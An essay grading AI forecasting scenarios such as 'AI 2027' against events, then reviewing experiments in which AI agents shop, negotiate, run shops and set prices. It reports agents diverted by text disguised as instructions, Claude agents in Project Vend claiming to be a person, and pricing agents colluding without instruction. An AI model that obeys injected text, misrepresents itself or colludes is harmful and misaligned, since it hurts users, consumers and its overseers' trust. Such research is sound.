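Two people have gone through the story in detail. Jonny, a LessWrong contributor, graded the sections on 2022, 2023 and 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). Collier discussed the whole story with Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

| Claim and its date in the story | What happened | Verdict |
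|---|---|---|
| AI revenue repays training costs within about a year (2023) | OpenAI was earning over $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 | Hit for Jonny and Collier |
| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls (2024) | The US restricted exports in late 2022 | Right event, wrong year for Collier |
| Nobody trains a substantially bigger model (2024) | Companies put more effort into efficiency but trained some bigger models | Hit for Jonny, doubtful for Collier |
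| New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | Most of the factories were late and the shortage got worse | Miss for both |
| AI matches experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation (2025) | An AI called Cicero played it well in 2022 | Early arrival, and games were not the route to useful agents |
| Models work longer, in "bureaucracies" (2025) | Developers built reasoning models and teams of agents | Hit for Collier |
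| AI propaganda helps split the internet into political territories (2026) | No such split | Miss, as Kokotajlo mostly concedes |
| AI assistants become useful (2026) | They did | Hit for Collier |

Jonny found 35 predictions and judged 19 of them right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. (His printed totals for the last two groups are 8 and 6, which don't match his yearly figures.) The share he judged fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. He thought the technical predictions did better than those about society.

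A hit rate means little without some measure of how hard the predictions were. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) gives 31 hits out of 59 for that yearly report's own forecasts, or 53%, close to Kokotajlo's 54%. Someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen could beat both rates. The report's forecasts looked only twelve months ahead, while Kokotajlo's looked up to three years ahead, but many of the report's were about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover.

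Jonny tried to deal with this by scoring each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Every prediction he marked wrong scored at least 3, so Kokotajlo's clear errors came from his riskier predictions. But Jonny assigned these scores in 2025, when it is hard to remember how surprising something would have seemed in 2021. He spent about an hour on the exercise and relied mostly on intuition. He also had an OpenAI model, o3-mini, grade the predictions for 2022 and 2023 without web access. Its marks for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 2, differed from his by 0.75 on average.

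Collier suggested that the error about chip factories was typical of people who expect fast AI progress, because they forget how long physical things take. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had also written that self-driving cars were still far off, and had expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026 when, by his account, there were already billions. The car example doesn't help his forecasting record much, since robotaxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but it does suggest that he had no consistent bias towards speed.

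### Agents and jobs in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, opens similarly, with agents that improve quickly but that people find unreliable. In mid-2025 the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. Coding agents take instructions through workplace chat programs and sometimes save their users days of work. By late 2026 the leading company, OpenBrain, sells a model that costs a tenth as much as its last one. AI has taken some jobs and created others. Junior software engineers struggle to find work, while people who can manage and check teams of AIs earn a great deal.

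In 2027 the effects inside OpenBrain are far ahead of those outside it. By March, 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Research on algorithms goes only four times faster, because coding was not the only bottleneck and experiments still need computing power. By June most of the company's human researchers can't usefully contribute. The effects reach the wider job market in July, when OpenBrain releases a cheap version of Agent-3 that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Companies almost stop hiring programmers, though consultants who help firms adopt AI do very well. The government responds with job training and unemployment insurance, and points to a booming stock market.

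CitriniResearch's memo and *AI 2027* therefore agree about office jobs but not about the economy. *AI 2027* describes no collapse in spending, and the most important workers AI replaces in it are AI researchers.

The early part of this account looks fairly accurate. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier. It also cites a paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development. In an August 2026 update, those economists put employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. AI may be only part of the cause. The decline also began before April 2025, so the scenario was partly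 extending an existing trend.

Revenue has grown faster than in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where the leading company reaches an annual rate of $55 billion by the end of 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's annual rate at over $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

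### How to measure a story's pace

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) sums up the scenario's first year in one number, a pace of roughly 65%. A pace of 100% would mean that things were changing as fast as in the story, and 50% would mean half as fast. The simplest way to calculate it is

pace = actual change / predicted change over the same period

For example, in *AI 2027*, AI systems improve from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill. The best real score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 19% of the scenario's pace. For other claims, it is easier to compare how long a change took. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion two months later, but OpenAI took about six months, or about a third of the scenario's pace.

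The overall figure ranges from 58% to 84%, depending on how the group averages the results of its 15 numerical predictions. The mean result is 75% and the median is 84%. The group instead averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave a lower figure of 58–66%. It reasonably argued that computing power, the subject of seven predictions, shouldn't count for nearly half the grade, since the main uncertainty is how capable a given amount of computing makes an AI.

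One of the lowest scores, 17%, was for research uplift, meaning how much faster AI companies make progress on software because they use AI. This score need not mean that progress was slow. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that the score came mostly from a revised estimate of the starting point. As an invented example, suppose the group thought that AI was speeding up research by 20% in early 2025 and predicted 40% by the end of the year, but later decided that the true figures were 5% and 23%. Measured from the old starting point, uplift rose by only 3 of the predicted 20 points, a pace of 15%. Measured from the new one, it rose by 18 points, a pace of 90%.

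The group had good reason to lower its estimate. METR, which tests AI systems, had run a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median estimate was that AI doubled their coding output. But the staff were judging their own productivity, and faster coding speeds up research as a whole by much less.

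Measuring the pace of events also assumes that they are following the story's path, only faster or slower, and some are not. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, whereas the AI Futures Project estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. A reader objected that the group never named the leader, and that different companies were ahead at different things. The size of the gap matters because much of the plot depends on one company having a secret model that nobody else can match, and a change of speed would not turn a close race into that situation.

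The group judged most of the non-numerical claims in *AI 2027* favourably, but some of these claims were easy to get right. For example, the group admitted that the scenario's long description of how companies train a model to follow written principles was already true when *AI 2027* came out.

Extending the 65% figure into the future is even riskier. In the story, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 changes that to about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so its adjusted estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030. But most of the 2025 predictions extended existing trends, and someone who expected AI to level off in 2027 could have made nearly all of them. A good grade for 2025 is therefore weak evidence that AI systems will soon transform AI research,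 the claim that makes the scenario alarming.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its grade for 2025 towards 75%. In its August update, it said that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as the story. An update listed under 10 November 2026 is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. The title is a new forecast, not evidence that events had caught up with the story.

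### titotal's critique of the timeline model

The AI Futures Project also published a statistical model to forecast when a company would build a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a physicist, criticized the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

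Part of the model uses METR's time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it can complete with a given reliability. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. The forecasters gave a lot of weight to the possibility that progress would keep speeding up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes *T* months, *n* doublings then take

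10*T*(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

months. However large *n* becomes, the total never exceeds 10*T*. If *T* is 4.5 months, the AI's time horizon becomes infinite within 45 months.

titotal's main objection was that this curve almost guarantees a superhuman coder soon, whatever today's AI can do. Take an AI with a horizon of 15 minutes and a target ten doublings away, at about 256 hours.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
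|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| About 0.9 seconds | 20 | 90 months | 40 months |

Making the AI a thousand times worse at the start delays the result by 45 months on the ordinary curve but by only about 10 on the accelerating one. The accelerating forecast therefore depends more on the shape of the curve than on the measurements. titotal also argued that the accelerating curve fitted METR's past data badly when run backwards. According to the formula, a single doubling would have taken about 13 months ten doublings earlier, nearly twice METR's average for 2019–2024.

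Some acceleration is plausible. An AI that can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one, and an AI that could match people at projects of any length would have an infinite horizon. But neither point shows that 10% is the right figure or that the acceleration has begun.

titotal also found that the curve in a widely shared graph had not come from the model at all. The AI Futures Project acknowledged the mistake and replaced the graph in December 2025. It had already revised the model in July, which moved its median date for a superhuman coder back by about a year and a half. The wrong graph complicates the later grading too. When the AI Futures Project compared METR's results with a path that the original model really produced, coding horizons were growing at 104% of the predicted pace. Against the curve that the public had seen, they were growing at 66%.

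Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, has described a different origin for its dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he said that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. If the dates came from Kokotajlo's judgment and not from the model, a fault in the model doesn't refute the story. But the model isn't independent support for the story either, though readers could easily take it that way, because the scenario's website used it to explain the forecast of a superhuman coder in early 2027. In that case, the dates deserve about as much confidence as Kokotajlo's judgment does.

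### Tracking a story that disclaims prediction

Since CitriniResearch said its memo was not a prediction, its invented headlines shouldn't count for or against the firm's foresight, whether or not they come true. But readers can still use them to check whether AI is replacing office workers as quickly as the memo assumes, and whether one stage leads to the next as it describes.

CitriniResearch imagined the S&P 500 reaching a high close to 8,000 in October 2026. This is nearly useless as a test of the scenario. The index was around 6,900 when the memo came out, and strategists at Deutsche Bank had already forecast 8,000 for the end of 2026. A rise to 8,000 would fit both their optimistic forecast and the period before the crash in the memo.

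The jobs marker is more informative. In the memo, a report published in October shows US job openings below 5.5 million, down 15% in a year, with about 1.7 unemployed people for every opening. The first two figures don't fit together very well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported about 7.2 million openings for August 2025, and a 15% fall from there would leave about 6.1 million. A grader who found 6.1 million openings could mark the memo right based on the percentage fall or wrong based on the number of openings.

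The actual unemployment rate was 4.2% in September 2026. This alone doesn't contradict the memo, in which the headline rate stays fairly normal in late 2026 and reaches 10.2% only in June 2028. But the memo's ratio of 1.7 unemployed people per job opening, with 5.5 million openings, implies about 9.4 million unemployed people, or 5.5% of an American labour force of roughly 170 million. At 4.2%, only about 7.1 million people are unemployed, and openings would have to fall to about 4.2 million to produce the same ratio. By this measure, the job market in September was clearly healthier than the memo's. To reach 10.2% by June 2028, unemployment would have to rise by six points in 21 months.

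ServiceNow usually reports its third-quarter results in the last week of October. In the memo, those results show growth in the value of new contracts slowing from 23% to 14%, the company cuts 15% of its staff, and its shares fall 18%. The contract figure would be hard to grade, because the company's results normally lead with subscription revenue and the value of signed contracts, not the growth rate that CitriniResearch invented. The share price is also a poor marker, since shares can fall for many reasons. The real test of the mechanism would be whether customers cancel licences because they have replaced staff with AI.

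A marker is useful to the extent that it is more likely if the mechanism is working than if it isn't. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the displacement spiral is beginning. If an S&P 500 of 8,000 is 60% likely with a spiral and 50% likely without one, seeing it should raise the reader's estimate to just under 12%. If licence cancellations like those in the memo, across several software companies, are 30% likely with a spiral and 3% likely without one, seeing them should raise the estimate from 10% to about 53%. These probabilities are only illustrative, but they show why a reader shouldn't just count the markers that came true.

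Some of the memo's next markers are better in this respect, because an ordinary AI boom would be less likely to produce them together. In its scenario, the yield on ten-year US government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2% over four months as investors start to expect weak spending, even though stocks hold up. Office job openings collapse at the end of 2026, while those in construction, healthcare and the trades stay fairly stable.

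### Forecasts with probabilities attached

The Forecasting Research Institute asks participants for probabilities so that it can score their answers. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported such a result in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score for this question is 0.95 and the specialists' is 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

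The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggested the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The panel also expects much slower long-term progress than Kokotajlo does. In a survey from April and May 2026, its median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform a professional in the top tenth in every mainly non-physical job.

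So far, *AI 2027* has predicted progress that was too fast, and the institute's median expert has predicted progress that was too slow. These errors concern different questions, so they don't imply that the truth lies halfway between 2027 and 2050. A person can expect high test scores and still doubt that they will lead to general intelligence soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes this point about Lifland and the founders of the AI company Mechanize, who disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal.

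Forecasters sometimes overestimate benchmark results. In a survey discussed in Epoch AI's article, they expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' sales by about half, so a single label such as "bullish" wouldn't describe their mistakes.

The panel's forecasts are easier to score because the questions, answers and scoring rule are set before the result is known. With a scenario, a grader has to decide afterwards which sentences count as predictions. But the scenario also describes how events might cause one another, which a list of separate probabilities does not. These records do not show that Kokotajlo is a better forecaster than the panel, because they did not answer the same questions.

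### Grading the author

Many scenario claims are too vague for two graders to agree on. Kokotajlo wrote of 2022 that "the hype is building", and Jonny counted this as a prediction. Someone could probably mark it correct after almost any year. Numbers help only if they describe something that people can measure. *AI 2027* gives a precise figure for companies' research uplift, but outsiders have to estimate the actual uplift from surveys and a few experiments.

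The people who grade scenarios are often close to the people who write them. Kokotajlo took part in Collier's review of his own work. Jonny was independent, but he changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was about to publish *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Lifland didn't check everything or endorse all the scores. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who had helped to write that scenario, said of Kokotajlo's 2021 story that "He got it all right", then listed several things Kokotajlo got wrong. The AI Futures Project's own grading has been harsher than Alexander's, and it publishes a spreadsheet of its numerical results, so readers can check the calculations.

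Readers also hear most about forecasters who turned out to be right. If 100 people each guessed at random on five yes-or-no questions, about three of them would get all five right, and those three might become well known. *2025 in AI predictions* collects a broader sample, and many of its entries did badly. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that artificial general intelligence, by his own definition, would arrive by the end of that year. Another commentator gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems in 2025. Someone who remembers only *What 2026 looks like* would overestimate how well bold AI forecasts usually do.

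Luck is probably not the main explanation for Kokotajlo's record, because he made dozens of fairly specific claims and few people wrote anything comparable in 2021. But if he was right that companies would turn language models into popular products, he was much more likely to be right about revenue, start-ups and hype too. His nineteen hits are therefore much weaker evidence than nineteen independent ones would be. He told Collier that he had "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. When she asked how much the record should make her trust *AI 2027*, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

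His main reason for caution was that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the 2021 story but more technological change. The 2021 story goes from models that predict text to agents that use it. *AI 2027* adds AI systems that learn continuously, new designs, huge organisations made of agents, and a dramatic acceleration of research. A good record on the earlier steps is some evidence about Kokotajlo's judgment, but he has no record yet of predicting steps like these.

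Kokotajlo asked anyone who used his mistakes against him to produce an equally detailed scenario from 2021 that had done better. This standard is fair for comparing forecasters but too strict for critics, who can show that a claim was wrong without having written a scenario themselves.

The AI Futures Project has said in advance which measures it will check at the end of 2026. If events are on the scenario's schedule, AI will be speeding up software research by a factor of 1.9, a leading company will be worth $2.5 trillion, and coding agents will complete tasks of about three working weeks with 80% reliability. The last measure is the most central to the scenario, but it may be impossible to grade. METR said in May 2026 that its measurements were unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, and three working weeks is about 120 hours.

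## Do real AI agents behave as the stories assume?

Researchers can test some parts of these scenarios before 2028. The stories commonly assume that AI agents buy on price and fit alone, that they can run a business without people, and that large groups of them coordinate in ways nobody planned. Since 2025, researchers have put agents in charge of small shops, had them trade with one another, and watched them on a social network for agents.

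### Taking the first offer

The shopping agents in CitriniResearch's memo check every delivery app before they order. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how well real agents shop in a simulated market they built at Microsoft. Some agents represented customers who wanted, for example, a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with live music. Others represented the restaurants. A customer's agent searched a directory, exchanged messages with restaurants, received offers and paid for one. The researchers repeated the test with contractors instead of restaurants. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

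Each purchase earned a score of

*V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price, *V* is what the order is worth to the customer, and *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price. If a meal usually costs $20, an agent that finds a suitable one for $18 scores 22, and an agent that pays $18 at a restaurant without live music scores −18.

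When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total score. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, though most of the commercial models still beat a shopper who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored everything else. As the list of search results grew from 3 businesses to 100, the total score fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

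Every model also favoured the first offer it received. The agents accepted that offer 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast sellers, but the smallest gap was about 4.5-fold: when hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. They say the businesses were identical in a related test of search rankings, but don't say whether this was also true here. If it was, an agent lost nothing by taking the first offer.

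Taking the first offer would be expensive in a market where prices differ. Suppose suitable sellers charge anything from $8 to $12, with every price equally likely. The cheapest of three sellers would charge $9 on average, and the cheapest of ten about $8.36. An agent that took the first offer would pay $10 on average, however many sellers there were. Sellers would then have more reason to answer quickly than to cut prices, and much of the price competition in CitriniResearch's story wouldn't happen.

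Some businesses in the experiment tried to cheat with invented awards, fake reviews or text disguised as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the disguised text often diverted every payment to the cheating business. Better models had therefore largely fixed this weakness by late 2025, but Sonnet 4.5 was still among the models that sometimes took the first offer every time. There don't seem to be published results from this market for models released in 2026.

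Labels on a web page can also sway agents. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimated how the layout of a shop page, its badges and its prices affected what agents bought. In September 2025, an "Overall Pick" badge multiplied a product's odds of selection by about nine, and a place in the top row roughly doubled them. The estimates also show how much more a product with the badge could cost and still be as attractive as the same product without it:

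price ratio = e^(*b*/*β*)

Here *b* is the effect of the badge and *β* is the agent's sensitivity to price. The September values, 2.183 and 1.957, give a ratio of about 3. The August values give about 2.4, so the behaviour shifted within a month. These ratios may be too high, because the estimated sensitivity to price may not hold for such large price differences. But when instructed to ignore position and put price first, the agent treated the badge as worth a price difference of only about 4%. So agents can shop almost entirely on price if told to. Their owners may not always want this, since a badge can be a real sign of quality.

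### Paying for a weaker agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the AI company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without checking back with them. In the version of the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later met to exchange the goods. Nearly half of the participants who answered said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

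The company ran the same market three more times without telling participants which version was real. In two of these runs, each person had a fifty-fifty chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the larger model used in the other runs. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

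Tomašev and colleagues had warned that better negotiators would win better deals for their users. This happened, but the employees with weaker agents didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, people rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. If people can't tell that their agent bargains badly, they have little reason to switch to a better one, so competition between the companies that sell agents may not solve the problem.

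### A shop with an AI manager

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It decided what to stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, filled the shelves.

The first version, in spring 2025, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. For part of one day, it claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic blamed many of these mistakes on inadequate tools and instructions, and suspected that training the model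 to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to discounts.

The second version used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic counted the required research among the most useful changes. Full accounts would also have to include the cost of the staff who helped the shop and the computing it used.

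The company had also added an AI chief executive to impose discipline on the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. This result matters for scenarios in which AI managers supervise AI workers, because a supervisor that makes the same mistakes as its staff won't catch many of them.

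It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from newer models, because the tools and instructions also changed and customers grew tired of trying to trick the shop. People still had to step in when the agents made mistakes. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also announced that a member of staff had been elected its chief executive, based on another employee's unsupported claim about the votes.

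Andon Labs has since opened businesses to the public. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market, where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) names one of Luna's errors in its headline. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, which draws on news reports, put the shop's revenue to date at only $2,000 and quotes one of the founders as saying that Luna could do each task individually but might lack something "more strategic". Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that the agent at Andon Labs' café ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using an oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded.

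All these businesses had human help by design. In the office shop, for example, the agent had to check with a person before buying anything. These businesses therefore can't show how far an agent could get alone, but they show that agents in 2025 and early 2026 often needed rescuing even in a very simple business.

How much this matters depends on the scenario. Critch's production web requires firms that can run with nobody in charge, while CitriniResearch's memo requires only that firms employ fewer people. At Andon Market, an AI manages people who work on the shop floor. This is close to the division of labour in the memo, where office jobs disappear first.

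### A crowd of agents

Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that the site claimed more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) later reported over 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, which means that more than a million agents had never written a post.

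Researchers disagree about what the active agents were doing. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests instead that the activity may be largely a thin imitation of human social media without sustained exchange, though it allows that social behaviour among agents could look very different from ours. A study cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that the top 10% of posts received about 97% of all upvotes.

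Agents can behave alike without coordinating. Those that run on similar models trained on the same human forums may write similar posts without reading one another's. Records of what agents posted can't distinguish coordination from similar training, but a researcher could do so by hiding other agents' posts from a randomly chosen group and seeing whether that group behaved differently.

It is also uncertain how much of the behaviour came from the agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users "in the interaction loop", but people set up the agents and can tell them what to do. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites an article titled "Hacking Moltbook: The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". The agents also came from many different systems, so no finding about Moltbook describes a particular model.

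There is stronger evidence from elsewhere: in August 2026, METR reported unplanned coordination among about 1,200 OpenAI agents.

### High prices without an agreement

Pricing experiments involve far fewer agents than Moltbook, but they make it easier to identify what causes coordination. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for AI systems keeping prices above the competitive level without being designed to collude. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found this in 2024 with pairs of sellers run by GPT-4.

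In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in a similar market for 200 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and had instructions to maximise its long-run profit. The agents couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention cooperation. Each product cost 1 to make. At the competitive price of 1.33, each seller would make a profit of about 0.08 per round. If all four acted as a single monopolist, they would charge 2.05 and earn about 0.20 each.

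A seller that undercuts to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 in that round. If the others then return to the competitive price for good, it earns only 0.08 in every later round. Let *δ* be how much the seller values the next round's profit compared with this round's. Undercutting in this way doesn't pay if

*δ* ≥ (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08) ≈ 0.54

A patient seller that expects retaliation should therefore keep its price high, even if nobody has agreed to anything.

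Lee measured the share of the extra profit available to a monopolist that sellers earned. Four sellers run by Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 79% of it, and four run by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite earned 72%. Sellers run by DeepSeek's Flash model earned 24%. Those run by GPT-5 nano earned none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly price and too many customers stopped buying. High prices alone therefore don't prove that sellers coordinated successfully. All four models were their makers' cheapest and ran with reasoning at the lowest setting, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

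In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set a high price and the others charged slightly less, so Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its own price after only about one in five new undercuts, so fear of retaliation can't fully explain the high prices in these markets.

Lee found that mixing models didn't generally make markets more competitive. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 agents and found that several other differences between sellers made them more competitive.

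| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one told to care only about the present | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The last row makes it hard to extend these results to large groups, since five agents could hardly keep prices up. Keppo and colleagues found similar patterns with GPT-5-mini, and explicit instructions to avoid collusion affected its behaviour. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the instructions didn't reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. Telling agents not to collude may therefore work only in some markets.

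The information agents see may matter more than the model they use. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) worked mostly with Gemini 3 Flash in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. In their main market, sellers offered identical goods and the cheapest seller got every customer. Agents that saw their rivals' past prices and set a new price each round kept prices high, leaving consumers with 15% of the gains from trade. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results, and changed their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds, competed so hard that consumers kept 95%. In a few runs with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, the first kind of agent still kept prices high, though single runs can't show how often this would happen.

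This result also weakens the step in CitriniResearch's story where comparison shopping by agents shrinks sellers' profit margins. A formula sent every customer in this market to the cheapest seller, yet prices still stayed high in some versions. Even if shopping agents learned to compare every offer, margins might survive as long as AI agents also set the prices.

### From a small market to an economy

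Agents are spreading through companies, but the available figures measure different things. Census survey figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis show that 22% of US firms used AI in any business function in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier, though many of these firms may use chatbots and no agents. McKinsey's August 2026 survey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. There doesn't seem to be a reliable public count of how much agents buy, so their share of shopping is unknown.

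If leading models don't choose on price and fit alone in a careful experiment, that refutes the general claim that today's agents do, even if the experiment is small and its restaurants are imaginary. A writer can still assume better agents in 2028, but should then explain what will have changed, which might be only a marketplace rule. In Bansal and colleagues' test, the leading models showed little preference for businesses at the top of a list, so a marketplace that collected offers for a minute and displayed them together might remove much of the advantage of replying first.

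Predicting the behaviour of a whole economy from such a test is much harder. The agents in Bansal and colleagues' market couldn't learn from earlier purchases. In a real market, companies would replace agents that wasted money, and dishonest sellers would look for new tricks. The customers in Lee's experiment followed a fixed formula and never lost their jobs to AI, so the experiment left out the link between wages and spending that CitriniResearch's spiral depends on.

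The effect of agents' mistakes on an economy also depends on whether they all make the same ones. Suppose *n* agents each misjudge a price by a random amount with standard deviation *σ*, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *ρ*. The average error then has a standard deviation of

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If a million agents make unrelated errors, their average error is typically only 0.1% as large as a single agent's, because the mistakes almost cancel out. If the correlation between agents' errors is 0.2, the figure is about 45%, and adding another million agents hardly changes it. After the first phase of its shop experiment, Anthropic warned that agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons. The correlation in a real economy would depend on how many firms relied on the same few models and gave their agents similar instructions, and researchers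 can't measure that in a market they have filled with agents themselves.

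## How are scenarios used in AI safety work?

People who work on AI safety write or act out scenarios of events they cannot test by experiment, such as a treaty between the United States and China or the loss of most office jobs. They use these scenarios to notice problems, test policies, rehearse crises and argue for plans. A scenario that serves one of these purposes well may be poor evidence when used for another.

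### Noticing problems

Writing a scenario forces the writer to decide what each company or government would do next, and the answer can be surprising. Kokotajlo gave jasmi.news an example from an unpublished scenario he wrote while working at OpenAI. He realised that once one company took a clear lead, the companies a few months behind would gain a reason to call for safety regulation.

Invented numbers can illustrate the incentive. If three companies each have a one-in-three chance of building the dominant AI, a rule that helps laggards catch up does little for any of them. If one company pulls ahead and has a 60% chance while its rivals have 20% each, a rule that made them equal again would lower the leader's chance by about 27 percentage points and raise each rival's by about 13.

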